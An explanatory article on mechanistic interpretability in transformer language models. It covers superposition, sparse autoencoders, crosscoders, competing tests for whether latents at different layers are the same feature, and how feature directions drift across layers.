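# How features change their role from layer to layer in transformer language models

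## Layers, features and the labels given to them

A transformer language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. It has a stack of layers, from a handful in small models to a hundred or so in large ones. Each layer takes in long lists of numbers, changes them somewhat and passes them on. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what these numbers represent. Its researchers describe a model's internal state with *features*, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this clause is negated", and give each one they find a short verbal label.

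The labels are convenient, but a feature labelled "negation" at layer 3 may not play the same role as one with that label at layer 20. In an early layer, the label may fit a feature that only marks that the word "not" occurred. In a later layer it may fit one that represents a negated idea, and near the end one that makes a particular next word more likely. Most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights released between 2019 and 2025, which are older than the leading systems of late 2026 and mostly much smaller.

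### One sentence on its way through a model

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Mammal" would be a good continuation and "frog" a bad one. The prompt is a useful test because "not" favours no answer on its own and matters only in combination with "amphibian".

A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may take two or three. If we assume for simplicity that every word here is one token, the prompt has nine token positions, with "not" at position 5, "amphibian" at position 7 and the final "a" at position 9. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 numbers. At this stage, the vector at position 7 contains no information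 about the other eight words.

Every layer then makes two additions to the vector at each position. One comes from *attention*, the only operation that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. To update position 9, a head computes a "query" from the vector there, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every position up to and including 9. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position's value. The weights sum to one. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at position 9. Because a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, "amphibian" at position 7 can carry information about the "not" before it from the first layer on, but the "is" at position 4, which comes before "not", never can.

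The other addition comes from the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which works at one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The MLP at position 7 can combine "amphibian" with whatever attention has already brought there, but it cannot read anything directly from position 5.

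Since attention and MLP both add to the vector and neither replaces it, the vector at a position after layer L is a plain sum:

```
h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)
```

Here `h_0` is the embedding. This running vector is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the picture of a shared channel that every component adds to. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that for any given input acts roughly like multiplication by a constant. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 9 by an output matrix to get one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

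Whatever layer 3 adds to the residual stream is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a component in between has added its opposite. A feature can therefore persist without any component recomputing it. But later layers add to the same vector, and the architecture doesn't require layer 20 to represent information the way layer 3 did.

### Why features are directions, and why there are so many

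A list of 512 numbers defines an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The best-known example comes from word vectors that predate the transformer. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

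Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, express the idea as a formula. If several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) equal x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is a fixed direction. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. They expect this arrangement because networks consist mostly of linear operations. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while information stored in a more complicated form would take several. They also explain why nobody expects the 512 coordinates of the residual stream to have individual meanings. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to compensate produces a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates.

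Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and committed only loosely to the one they preferred. They wrote mainly about features of the input. The survey defines a feature more broadly, as a structure in the activations that predicts and causally influences the "presence or expression" of a concept. This definition allows for features that concern upcoming words, which the last layers of a next-word predictor probably need.

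Text has far more than 512 properties worth representing. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, trained networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

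The price is interference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what a measurement along the direction of feature i picks up:

```
reading_i = x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j     summed over every other feature j
```

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinearity with a suitable threshold can remove errors of that size if few features are present at once, so the argument depends heavily on features being rare. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and such neurons are common, but Barez and colleagues point out that they can arise for other reasons.

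### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many such sums. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia models. In slightly more general notation than theirs, an SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

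```
encoder:         c = ReLU(E x + b)
decoder:         r = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_m d_m
training loss:   ‖x − r‖² + α (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m)
```

Each of the m entries is a *latent*, and m is larger than the number of dimensions, often many times larger. The i-th row of E is the latent's *encoder direction*. Together with the offset b, it determines whether the latent is active and how strongly (c_i). The vector d_i is the latent's *decoder direction*, which the latent contributes to the reconstruction r when it is active. The loss has one term that penalizes bad reconstruction and another that penalizes using too many latents, and α sets their relative weight. SAE designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking every c_i and lengthening every d_i, without changing the reconstruction.

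Cunningham and colleagues used the same direction to encode and decode each latent, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should match the one that defines it. Many other SAEs learn the two directions separately, so a latent can be activated by one thing and contribute something different to the reconstruction. Newer designs also replace the plain ReLU, either with a learned threshold for each latent or with a rule that keeps only the k largest values. Collections of trained SAEs are available for some open models, notably Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

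A latent is only a candidate for a feature. The training that produces it rewards compact reconstruction of activations, and a direction can help with that even if the model's later layers don't use it.

An SAE also normally belongs to a single place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8. Suppose latent 9508 of that SAE is active on negated clauses. The number 9508 is a row in a table whose order is arbitrary. Someone who wants to study layer 9 trains another SAE, from its own random starting point, and latent 9508 there may be active on cookery terms. Since the stream at layer 9 is the stream at layer 8 plus two additions, some latent in the new dictionary quite possibly does related work, but the researcher has to go and find it. (A *crosscoder*, a dictionary trained on several layers at once, has the link built in.)

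### Reading a vector and testing it

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. On the amphibian prompt, one could apply it to the vector at position 9 after each layer to see where "mammal" first comes near the top. Researchers also use it on decoder directions to see which tokens a latent would promote. It shows what a vector would do to the output if no further layers followed. But a middle layer may hold information for later layers in a form that the output matrix does not turn into meaningful tokens, so a list of gibberish is weak evidence that the vector contains nothing.

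A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations from one layer, for instance to separate negated sentences from affirmative ones. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property, such as the word "not" rather than negation itself. As a check, some researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

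*Steering* tests a direction by intervening on the model. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The direction may be an SAE decoder direction, the weights of a probe, or the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has causal influence at that layer. This does not show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because a large enough addition can disturb several features at once or work through a route that normal text never activates.

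*Patching* swaps real activations between two runs. In the standard form, as Zhao describes it, a clean input produces the behaviour and a corrupted input does not. For the amphibian sentence, the corrupted version might be "An animal that is also an amphibian is a", which keeps the positions aligned. The researcher might copy the layer-10 vector at position 7 from the clean run into the corrupted run, then measure the logit of "mammal" minus the logit of "frog". If that difference is 2 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the patch has recovered 4 of the 5 lost points, a score of 0.8.

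A high score means that the vector carried information that matters for this behaviour on these prompts, though it may not be the only cause. A low score does not rule out the vector's involvement, because a second pathway may have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues patched more finely, replacing only the contributions of chosen latents and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

### Where the labels come from

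An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so people write few of the labels by hand. The usual method adapts one that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised in 2023 for single neurons. A program runs a large body of text through the model and collects passages that activate a given latent, typically those that activate it most strongly. A second language model writes a short description of what these passages have in common. A further step scores the description by how well it predicts the latent's activation on other text.

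Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to label latents in layer 1, which produced labels such as "parts of individual names, especially last names" and "legal terms and court case references". Both labels describe text that the model has processed. The procedure doesn't test how a latent affects the output, a limitation its users acknowledged. The label also doesn't record the layer, although the evidence for it comes from one latent in one dictionary at one layer.

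Three latents in the same model, at layers 2, 14 and 28, could all be active on the amphibian sentence. The layer 2 latent is active at position 5 whenever the token there is "not". The layer 14 latent is active at position 7, on things the text has excluded. The layer 28 latent is active at position 9 and raises the logit of "mammal". The passages that activate them most would nearly all contain a "not", so a labelling model could reasonably label each one "negation". To decide whether a label given at one layer also applies at another, we first need a criterion for when latents at different layers count as the same feature.

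## What makes two features at different layers the same feature

The claim that a feature changes between layer 5 and layer 20 assumes that the same feature is present at both layers. Whether two latents count as the same feature depends on the test used. Researchers use at least four tests, often without stating which, and these can give different results for the same pair of latents.

### Four tests of sameness

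Under the *direction test*, two latents are the same feature if they point the same way, so a feature that rotates between layers counts as a new feature. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) builds in this test by training a single SAE on the residual stream from all layers, so a latent has the same direction wherever it is active. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) starts from a separate SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 and pairs the latents from different layers whose weights differ least, which takes the length of the weight vectors into account as well as their direction.

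Lawson and colleagues found that a latent in their Pythia models was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer differed from token to token. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Either the information was short-lived, or it continued in a direction that belonged to another latent. To allow for the second possibility, they repeated the analysis after converting each layer's vectors into roughly the coordinates of the last layer, using a learned map called a tuned lens. The results were much the same.

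Under the *input test*, direction is irrelevant, and two latents are the same feature if they are active on the same tokens in the same contexts. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this with

```
input similarity = mean(c_i c_j) / √( mean(c_i²) × mean(c_j²) )
```

where c_i and c_j are the activations of the two latents and the means run over a large sample of text. The result is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

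*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) points out that crosscoders rely on the input test. A crosscoder latent has one activation value per token and a separate decoder direction for every layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer and it still counts as the same feature. A latent that stops responding to half of its former inputs is at best partly the same. The result also depends on the text sampled. If the sample contains no phrases like "not only cheap but good", where "not" does not deny that the thing is cheap, a latent for the word "not" and a latent for negated statements may look identical.

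Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a latent's direction and the inputs that activate it do not constrain each other. Two latents from different dictionaries can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but be active in exact proportion, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Their proof concerns dictionaries trained at a single place in the model, so comparing directions and comparing inputs can give different answers even within one layer.

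Under the *effect test*, two latents are the same feature if they have the same effect on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which applies this idea to single tokens. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change to the residual stream would alter the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying that average by the output matrix gives each vocabulary token a direction at that layer, and pushing the residual stream along this direction favours the token. The vector for "solid" may therefore point in a different direction at every layer, whereas the logit lens uses the same direction for "solid" throughout. By the effect test, a feature can rotate between layers and remain the same feature, but it changes if it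 starts to promote different words.

"The same effect" can mean two things, though. One is the effect of forcing a latent on, as in steering. Suvorikova and colleagues instead remove a latent's contribution on ordinary text and compare the resulting changes in the output input by input. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also compares latents by removal, in an image model. If the rest of the network responded linearly, then

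```
effect similarity = input similarity × cosine of the two directions
                    after the rest of the network has transformed them
```

Suvorikova and colleagues derive this for two dictionaries at one layer, but the same algebra works for two layers if each direction is passed through the layers that follow it. Since a cosine is at most 1, effect similarity measured by removal cannot exceed input similarity. Two latents that promote the same word but are never active together score 0 on this measure, although they would have similar effects in a steering experiment.

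The effect test also works less well for features whose effect depends on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines latents in Gemma-2-2B that help with tasks such as copying or translating a word given in the prompt. Copying "apple" raises different logits from copying "car", so a copying latent has no fixed effect on the vocabulary. Of 239 such latents, 159 fitted none of the geometric patterns tested. Negation is probably similar, since the words that "not" makes more likely depend on what it negates.

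In the *causal-variable test*, a researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, with a few named variables and rules connecting them, and then looks for each variable in the network by patching. Two vectors at different layers are the same feature if replacing either one changes the output as the causal model predicts for a change in the same variable. Studies of causal abstraction, which test whether a simple causal model describes a network, work this way, and some look for a polarity variable. By this test, a feature has changed when nothing at some layer represents its variable any longer, or when another variable has taken its place. The result depends on how good the causal model is, and another model of the same task may have different variables.

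### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary model is given the text "The metal is not liquid. It is" and should continue with "solid". Its directions have only two coordinates, to keep the arithmetic simple. At layer 5, a latent labelled "negation word seen" is active on "not" and has the direction (1, 0). Increasing its activation makes "solid" more likely.

At layer 20, latent A is active on exactly the same inputs as the layer-5 latent, but points along (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the layer-5 latent is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Suppose no later component uses A, so changing its activation doesn't affect the answer. Latent B points along (1, 0) and makes "solid" more likely, but it is active only when the model is about to write "solid".

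The causal-variable test requires an account of the task, which here has three variables: the polarity of the first sentence, the state that sentence names, and the answer. If the polarity is affirmative, the answer is the named state, and if it is negative, the answer is the opposite state. If we change the prompt to "The metal is now solid. It is", pushing the layer-5 latent makes the model treat the first sentence as negated, so "liquid" becomes more likely. Pushing B still favours "solid". The layer-5 latent therefore carries polarity, while B carries the answer. A probe could read polarity accurately from A, but A no longer has any causal effect.

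| Latent at layer 20 | Cosine with the layer-5 latent | Active on the same inputs | Pushing it favours "solid" in the first prompt | Acts as the polarity variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| B | 1.0 | no | yes | no |

The layer-5 latent matches B in direction and effect, but it matches A in the inputs that activate it. It matches neither under the causal-variable test. It is therefore correct to say that the negation feature became more selective between layers 5 and 20 if the layers are compared by direction, and that it rotated and lost its influence if they are compared with a crosscoder.

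Combining tests doesn't settle whether two latents are the same feature. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a criterion from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Extended to pairs of latents, the criterion would require the same inputs and the same effect, and neither A nor B has both.

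For real latents, the direction test and the input test often agree. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the automatic labels of latents in different layers. The average similarity of the labels was 0.682 for pairs of latents with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs whose directions had little in common. Since such labels mostly describe inputs, this suggests that the two tests largely agreed. But the closely matched pairs were overwhelmingly latents for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott". Names are about the easiest features to carry unchanged from one layer to the next, whereas the model has to do more with a word like "not".

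### Four kinds of change

In direction drift, a feature changes direction between layers but keeps its role. If A had also controlled the answer in the way the layer-5 latent does, polarity would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and nothing else would have changed. Lindsey and colleagues saw a good deal of direction drift in their crosscoder. It matters for reusing a probe or a steering vector at another layer, but it does not by itself change the information the model represents about the sentence.

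A feature can also come to cover a narrower or broader set of inputs. Suppose one latent is active on every "not", and a later one only where "not" applies to a physical state. If the later latent activates as strongly as the earlier one in those cases, and they contain a quarter of the earlier latent's total squared activation, the input similarity of the two latents is √¼, or 0.5. A broadening by the same proportion would also score 0.5, so telling the two changes apart requires checking which latent is active without the other.

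When a feature shifts from reporting to producing, its main connection changes from the text already read to the word about to be written. An ordinary latent can be mistaken for evidence of such a shift, because what activates it often differs from what it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described 215 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B in two ways, by what activates each one and by which words it promotes when amplified. In 70.7% of cases, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. For example, one latent at layer 12 is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A researcher who compared the inputs of an early latent with the outputs of a late one could mistake this kind of difference for a change between layers, so they need to measure the inputs and outputs of both latents.

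The same caution applies to directions computed without an SAE. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed a *concept vector* for each concept by taking the average activation on texts about it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. For mathematical concepts in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the concept vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction at the same layer that most strongly made the model write the concept's name. So a single layer can have one direction for reading a concept and another for writing its name.

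Finally, a new variable can replace an old one that the model used to compute it. "Solid" in the example follows from "not" and "liquid" together. Holding the old variable fixed and varying the other input distinguishes replacement from the other changes. When "not liquid" becomes "not solid", polarity stays the same but the answer flips, so no rotation or narrowing of a polarity feature could produce B. B is also an output feature, so someone who studied only outputs would see a shift towards producing and miss that B contains information about the metal that the earlier latent lacked.

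### Polysemanticity, splitting and training

Three other phenomena can look like these changes. The first is *polysemanticity*, where a latent or neuron responds to several unrelated things at one layer. If a latent at layer 5 is active on "not" and on cookery terms, and its counterpart at layer 20 is active only on "not", the input test will show a narrowing. But negation may play the same role at both layers, and the layer 5 dictionary may just have failed to separate it from cookery.

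*Feature splitting* comes from the size of the dictionary. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where an SAE with about 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. All three SAEs were applied to the middle layer of the same model. If a researcher used a small SAE at layer 5 and a large one at layer 20, every broad feature might seem to split into narrower ones between those layers.

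Using SAEs of equal size reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs of identical size on one layer of a very small model, TinyStories-1M, changing only the random starting point. They matched latents between SAEs by how much of each latent's activity had a counterpart in the other SAE. For two latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my", the match covered 98.75% of one latent's activity but only 54.76% of the other's. Comparisons between layers need this kind of baseline, because some mismatch appears even when the model and layer are the same.

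Papers also use "drift" for change during training, which is a separate matter because the layer stays fixed while the model's weights change. *Capsule Lens* (2026) follows concept directions at layer 27 of a model over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The concepts it plots end at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.018 to 0.033 from where they began. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a model before and after another kind of reinforcement learning. New probes trained on each version worked almost perfectly at the layers tested, even though the directions separating the two classes had changed substantially. The tests of sameness also apply to these comparisons, but the results cannot show what happens to a feature while a finished model processes one sentence.

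### The objection that there are only different features

A sceptic might accept all of this and still deny that any feature changes from layer to layer. The argument goes as follows:

1. A latent, probe or concept vector belongs to the layer whose activations researchers used to fit it.
2. Once training is over, its directions are fixed numbers, the same for every sentence.
3. A thing changes only if that same thing has a property at one point and lacks it at another.
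4. Nothing in the model makes a latent at layer 20 the continuation of a particular latent at layer 5.
5. So no feature changes across layers. There are different features at different layers, and people have given some of them the same name.

For ordinary SAEs, the first two premises are true. A crosscoder latent does belong to many layers, but the sceptic can answer that its designers built in the link between layers. In a hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through five layers, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would contain 13 latents for these features, with many causal arrows that only show a feature persisting. An ideal crosscoder would contain three latents. On the sceptic's view, 13 is the true number and the crosscoder's three latents are a convenient summary.

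The fourth premise is too strong as stated. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector written at layer 5 can reach layer 20 unchanged. In that case, the features at the two layers are the same because the residual stream has carried the same vector forward. This doesn't help with A, which has rotated, or with B, which a later layer has written along the old direction.

A more practical reply is that people already use the same name for features at different layers and draw conclusions from it. Ronge and colleagues found three latents in Llama-3.1-8B, at layers 6, 19 and 29, with the identical label "references to coffee". The three activated differently on the same coffee-related text and had different effects when used for steering, and the one at layer 29 also activated on "coffin". Concept vectors are also given one name across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) estimates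 a concept's direction anew at each layer and treats the results as stages of one concept, although the average cosine between the directions at the start and end of the layers where the concept takes shape is only 0.285. An engineer who builds a deception monitor at one layer and refits it at another will probably keep the name, and may assume that the earlier tests still apply. If the sceptic is right, each use of a shared name has to be justified separately, using some test of whether the features are the same.

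Most of the disagreement goes away once the test for sameness is stated. In the invented example, both sides can accept that no latent changes and that the direction that records polarity differs between layers 5 and 20. Apparent contradictions in the literature can be resolved in a similar way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes feature representations as dependent on the layer, and also cites evidence that a direction can keep its meaning across layers. Both can be true if the typical content of layers varies with depth while some directions keep their meaning.

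A definition cannot settle whether treating several latents as a single feature gives a true picture of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler causal account a crosscoder gives probably differs from that of the underlying model, which may perform computation at steps where the crosscoder treats the feature as only persisting.

The other question is how much of an observed change belongs to the feature itself. Gangloff found that a mathematical concept's vector at one layer had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 with its vector at the next. Vectors for "pseudo-concepts", which he built from randomly drawn texts, changed by the same amount. The pattern of similarities among the real concepts hardly changed from layer to layer, though it may look steadier than it is because the same texts, with the same noise, were used at every layer. But if vectors built from random texts rotate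 as much as those of real concepts, a rotated negation direction is evidence of a change in negation only when it has rotated further than the vectors around it, or in a different way.

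## When the same information changes direction

Measuring direction drift requires a way to recognise the same feature at two layers without relying on its direction. A crosscoder matches features by their inputs and lets their directions differ between layers. The cosine between a feature's directions at layers 5 and 6, for example, then shows how far the direction has turned.

### How a crosscoder works

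Suppose a model has 18 layers. For each token, the crosscoder takes in 18 vectors, a_1 to a_18, which are the states of the residual stream after each layer. If e(i,l) and d(i,l) are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i at layer l, it computes

```
activation:       c_i = ReLU( e(i,1)·a_1 + e(i,2)·a_2 + … + e(i,18)·a_18 + b_i )
reconstruction:   r_l = c_1 d(1,l) + c_2 d(2,l) + … + c_m d(m,l) + offset_l
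training loss:    Σ_l ‖a_l − r_l‖²  +  α Σ_i c_i ( ‖d(i,1)‖ + … + ‖d(i,18)‖ )
```

The first line adds evidence from all layers, so a latent can become active because several layers each contain a little of what it detects. In the second line, the same activation c_i multiplies a different decoder direction d(i,l) at each layer. The length, or norm, of d(i,l) determines how much the latent contributes at layer l. A latent whose decoder norm is zero at layer 3 contributes nothing to that layer's reconstruction.

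The penalty in the third line counts an active latent's norm at every layer. A latent with norm 1 at four layers and 0 elsewhere adds 4α to the loss per unit of activation, as much as four single-layer latents would, though it uses only one dictionary entry. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the square root of the summed squares, which would reduce 4α to 2α and so favour latents that span layers. They preferred the plain sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and suits a search for latents that belong to particular layers.

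In this basic version, a latent's activation depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, so no component at layer 3 could compute it. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a version in which each latent reads a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This version follows the order in which the model computes, but it needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well as the basic version.

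### Latents that last but turn

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and, for comparison, a separate SAE on each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, although at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. The layers evidently share a good deal of structure.

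The team then plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked at one layer and fell off on either side. The fall was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents kept a substantial norm across most or all layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature jointly, or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it, and the norms alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

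The directions were less uniform. Some latents kept nearly the same direction wherever their norm was appreciable, while others changed direction about as quickly as their norm faded. A few of the examples persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. Overall, the directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even across layers where the norm stayed strong. If the residual stream only carried these features forward, their directions would not change, so later layers must be adding something to them.

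In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that MLPs relay many features without modifying them nonlinearly, but along a different axis. They trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before one MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the output the MLP adds to it. The relative norms of each latent's two decoder vectors sorted the latents into three clear groups, present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For latents with 30% to 70% of their norm on the output side, the two decoder directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely.

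Relaying of this kind would change a feature's direction without erasing anything. Suppose a feature starts out along (1, 0, 0, 0), and three successive MLPs each add an equally strong copy along a new perpendicular axis. The feature now points along (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the original direction. The first coordinate hasn't changed, so a probe that reads it works as well as before, apart from any interference from other features. A falling cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the old direction has stopped carrying the information.

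Lindsey and colleagues presented these results as preliminary, and they did not systematically check what the latents meant.

### Do crosscoder latents really span layers?

The drift result assumes that a crosscoder latent stands for one feature at all the layers where its norm is large. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders largely fail to find such features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight points in the residual stream, spanning the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They then scored each latent in two ways:

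```
norm coherence        = ( N_1 + … + N_8 ) / (largest N_l)
functional coherence  = ( S_1 + … + S_8 ) / (largest S_l)

N_l = the latent's decoder norm at layer l
S_l = average relative change in the latent's activation when the
      crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer l
```

Both scores run from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers count equally. Suppose blanking out layer 5 changes a latent's activation by 80%, and blanking out any other layer changes it by 10%. Functional coherence is then 1.5 / 0.8, or about 1.9. The same latent could have equal decoder norms in all layers, which would give it a norm coherence of 8.

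Real latents looked much like this example. In the crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. The typical latent helped reconstruct all eight layers, but its activation depended mostly on one or two of them.

Demou and colleagues attribute this to two gaps in the training, which neither ties a latent's directions at different layers to one another nor penalizes a latent that depends on a single layer. Their fmxcoder addresses both. The encoder weights form a three-dimensional array indexed by coordinate, latent and layer. An ordinary crosscoder learns each entry of the array separately. An fmxcoder computes the entries from three smaller learned tables, one per axis, so that all latents share a set of layer patterns. It computes the decoder weights the same way. Training also blanks out each layer's input at random, 5% of the time in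 the main version, while still requiring the fmxcoder to reconstruct every layer. A latent that depends on one layer therefore fails whenever that layer's input is missing.

On Pythia-410M, neither change raised functional coherence by itself, but together they roughly doubled it. The F1 scores in the table are averages over six datasets. F1 combines precision and recall into a score out of 100, and here it measures how well latents pick out classes such as news topics or programming languages.

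| Dictionary for Pythia-410M | Functional coherence | Reconstruction error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | not applicable | 0.03 | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | about 2 | 0.05 | 47.4 |
| fmxcoder without masking | about 2 | 0.03 | 74.3 |
| fmxcoder with masking | about 4 | 0.03 | 68.1 |

Randomly blanking out layers (masking) raised coherence but lowered the classification score. The large gain in classification must therefore come from the shared tables, and it is not evidence that latents that depend on many layers are better in general.

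The latents do seem to differ in kind. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a latent for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherences were similar, at 6.7 and 5.8. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, found 3,319 latents with a shared meaning in this fmxcoder and only 405 in the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues warn that such a judge is not always reliable on this distinction, and they trained each variant only once.

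The figure of about two layers may not hold for Anthropic's crosscoder. Demou and colleagues trained only on reconstruction error, with a limit on how many latents could be active, so a latent could have large norms at many layers without penalty. Anthropic's objective penalized every norm, and the norms of most latents peaked at one layer.

The criticism changes what a decoder direction is evidence of. If a latent takes its activation from layer 5 alone, its decoder direction at layer 12 is whatever best accompanies that signal at layer 12. This may be the same information in a new direction, or different information that usually occurs alongside it. A latent that detects the word "not" at layer 5 could have the direction for negated statements at layer 12 because the two tend to occur together. The crosscoder would show this as one feature changing direction, although a new variable had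 replaced the old one. The experiment around a single MLP has the same weakness, since its encoders read only the input side by design. So the crosscoder results establish that the directions associated with a given signal change from layer to layer, but not that the information stays the same.

### Drift in vectors that stand for nothing

Drift also appears when measured without crosscoders. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions across the layers of four models, each 28 to 34 layers deep. The absolute cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 two layers apart and close to the level of random directions eight layers apart. One type of direction, labelled "risk-persona", still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. The pattern of similarities between different directions within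 a layer, however, was present at every depth.

These two observations are consistent if all the directions rotate together. If two arrows 30 degrees apart both turn by 60 degrees in the same direction, each has a cosine of only 0.5 with its original direction, but the cosine between the two arrows is still 0.87.

Other work supports the idea of a general turn between layers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that the tuned lens needs a separate learned map for each layer because the coordinates change from layer to layer. It also cites two direct measurements. Bhattacharya and Kolli split each step between layers into a rigid rotation and a remainder. Fernando and Guitchounts found that rotation dominates in early layers, while late layers come closer to stretching the space along fixed axes.

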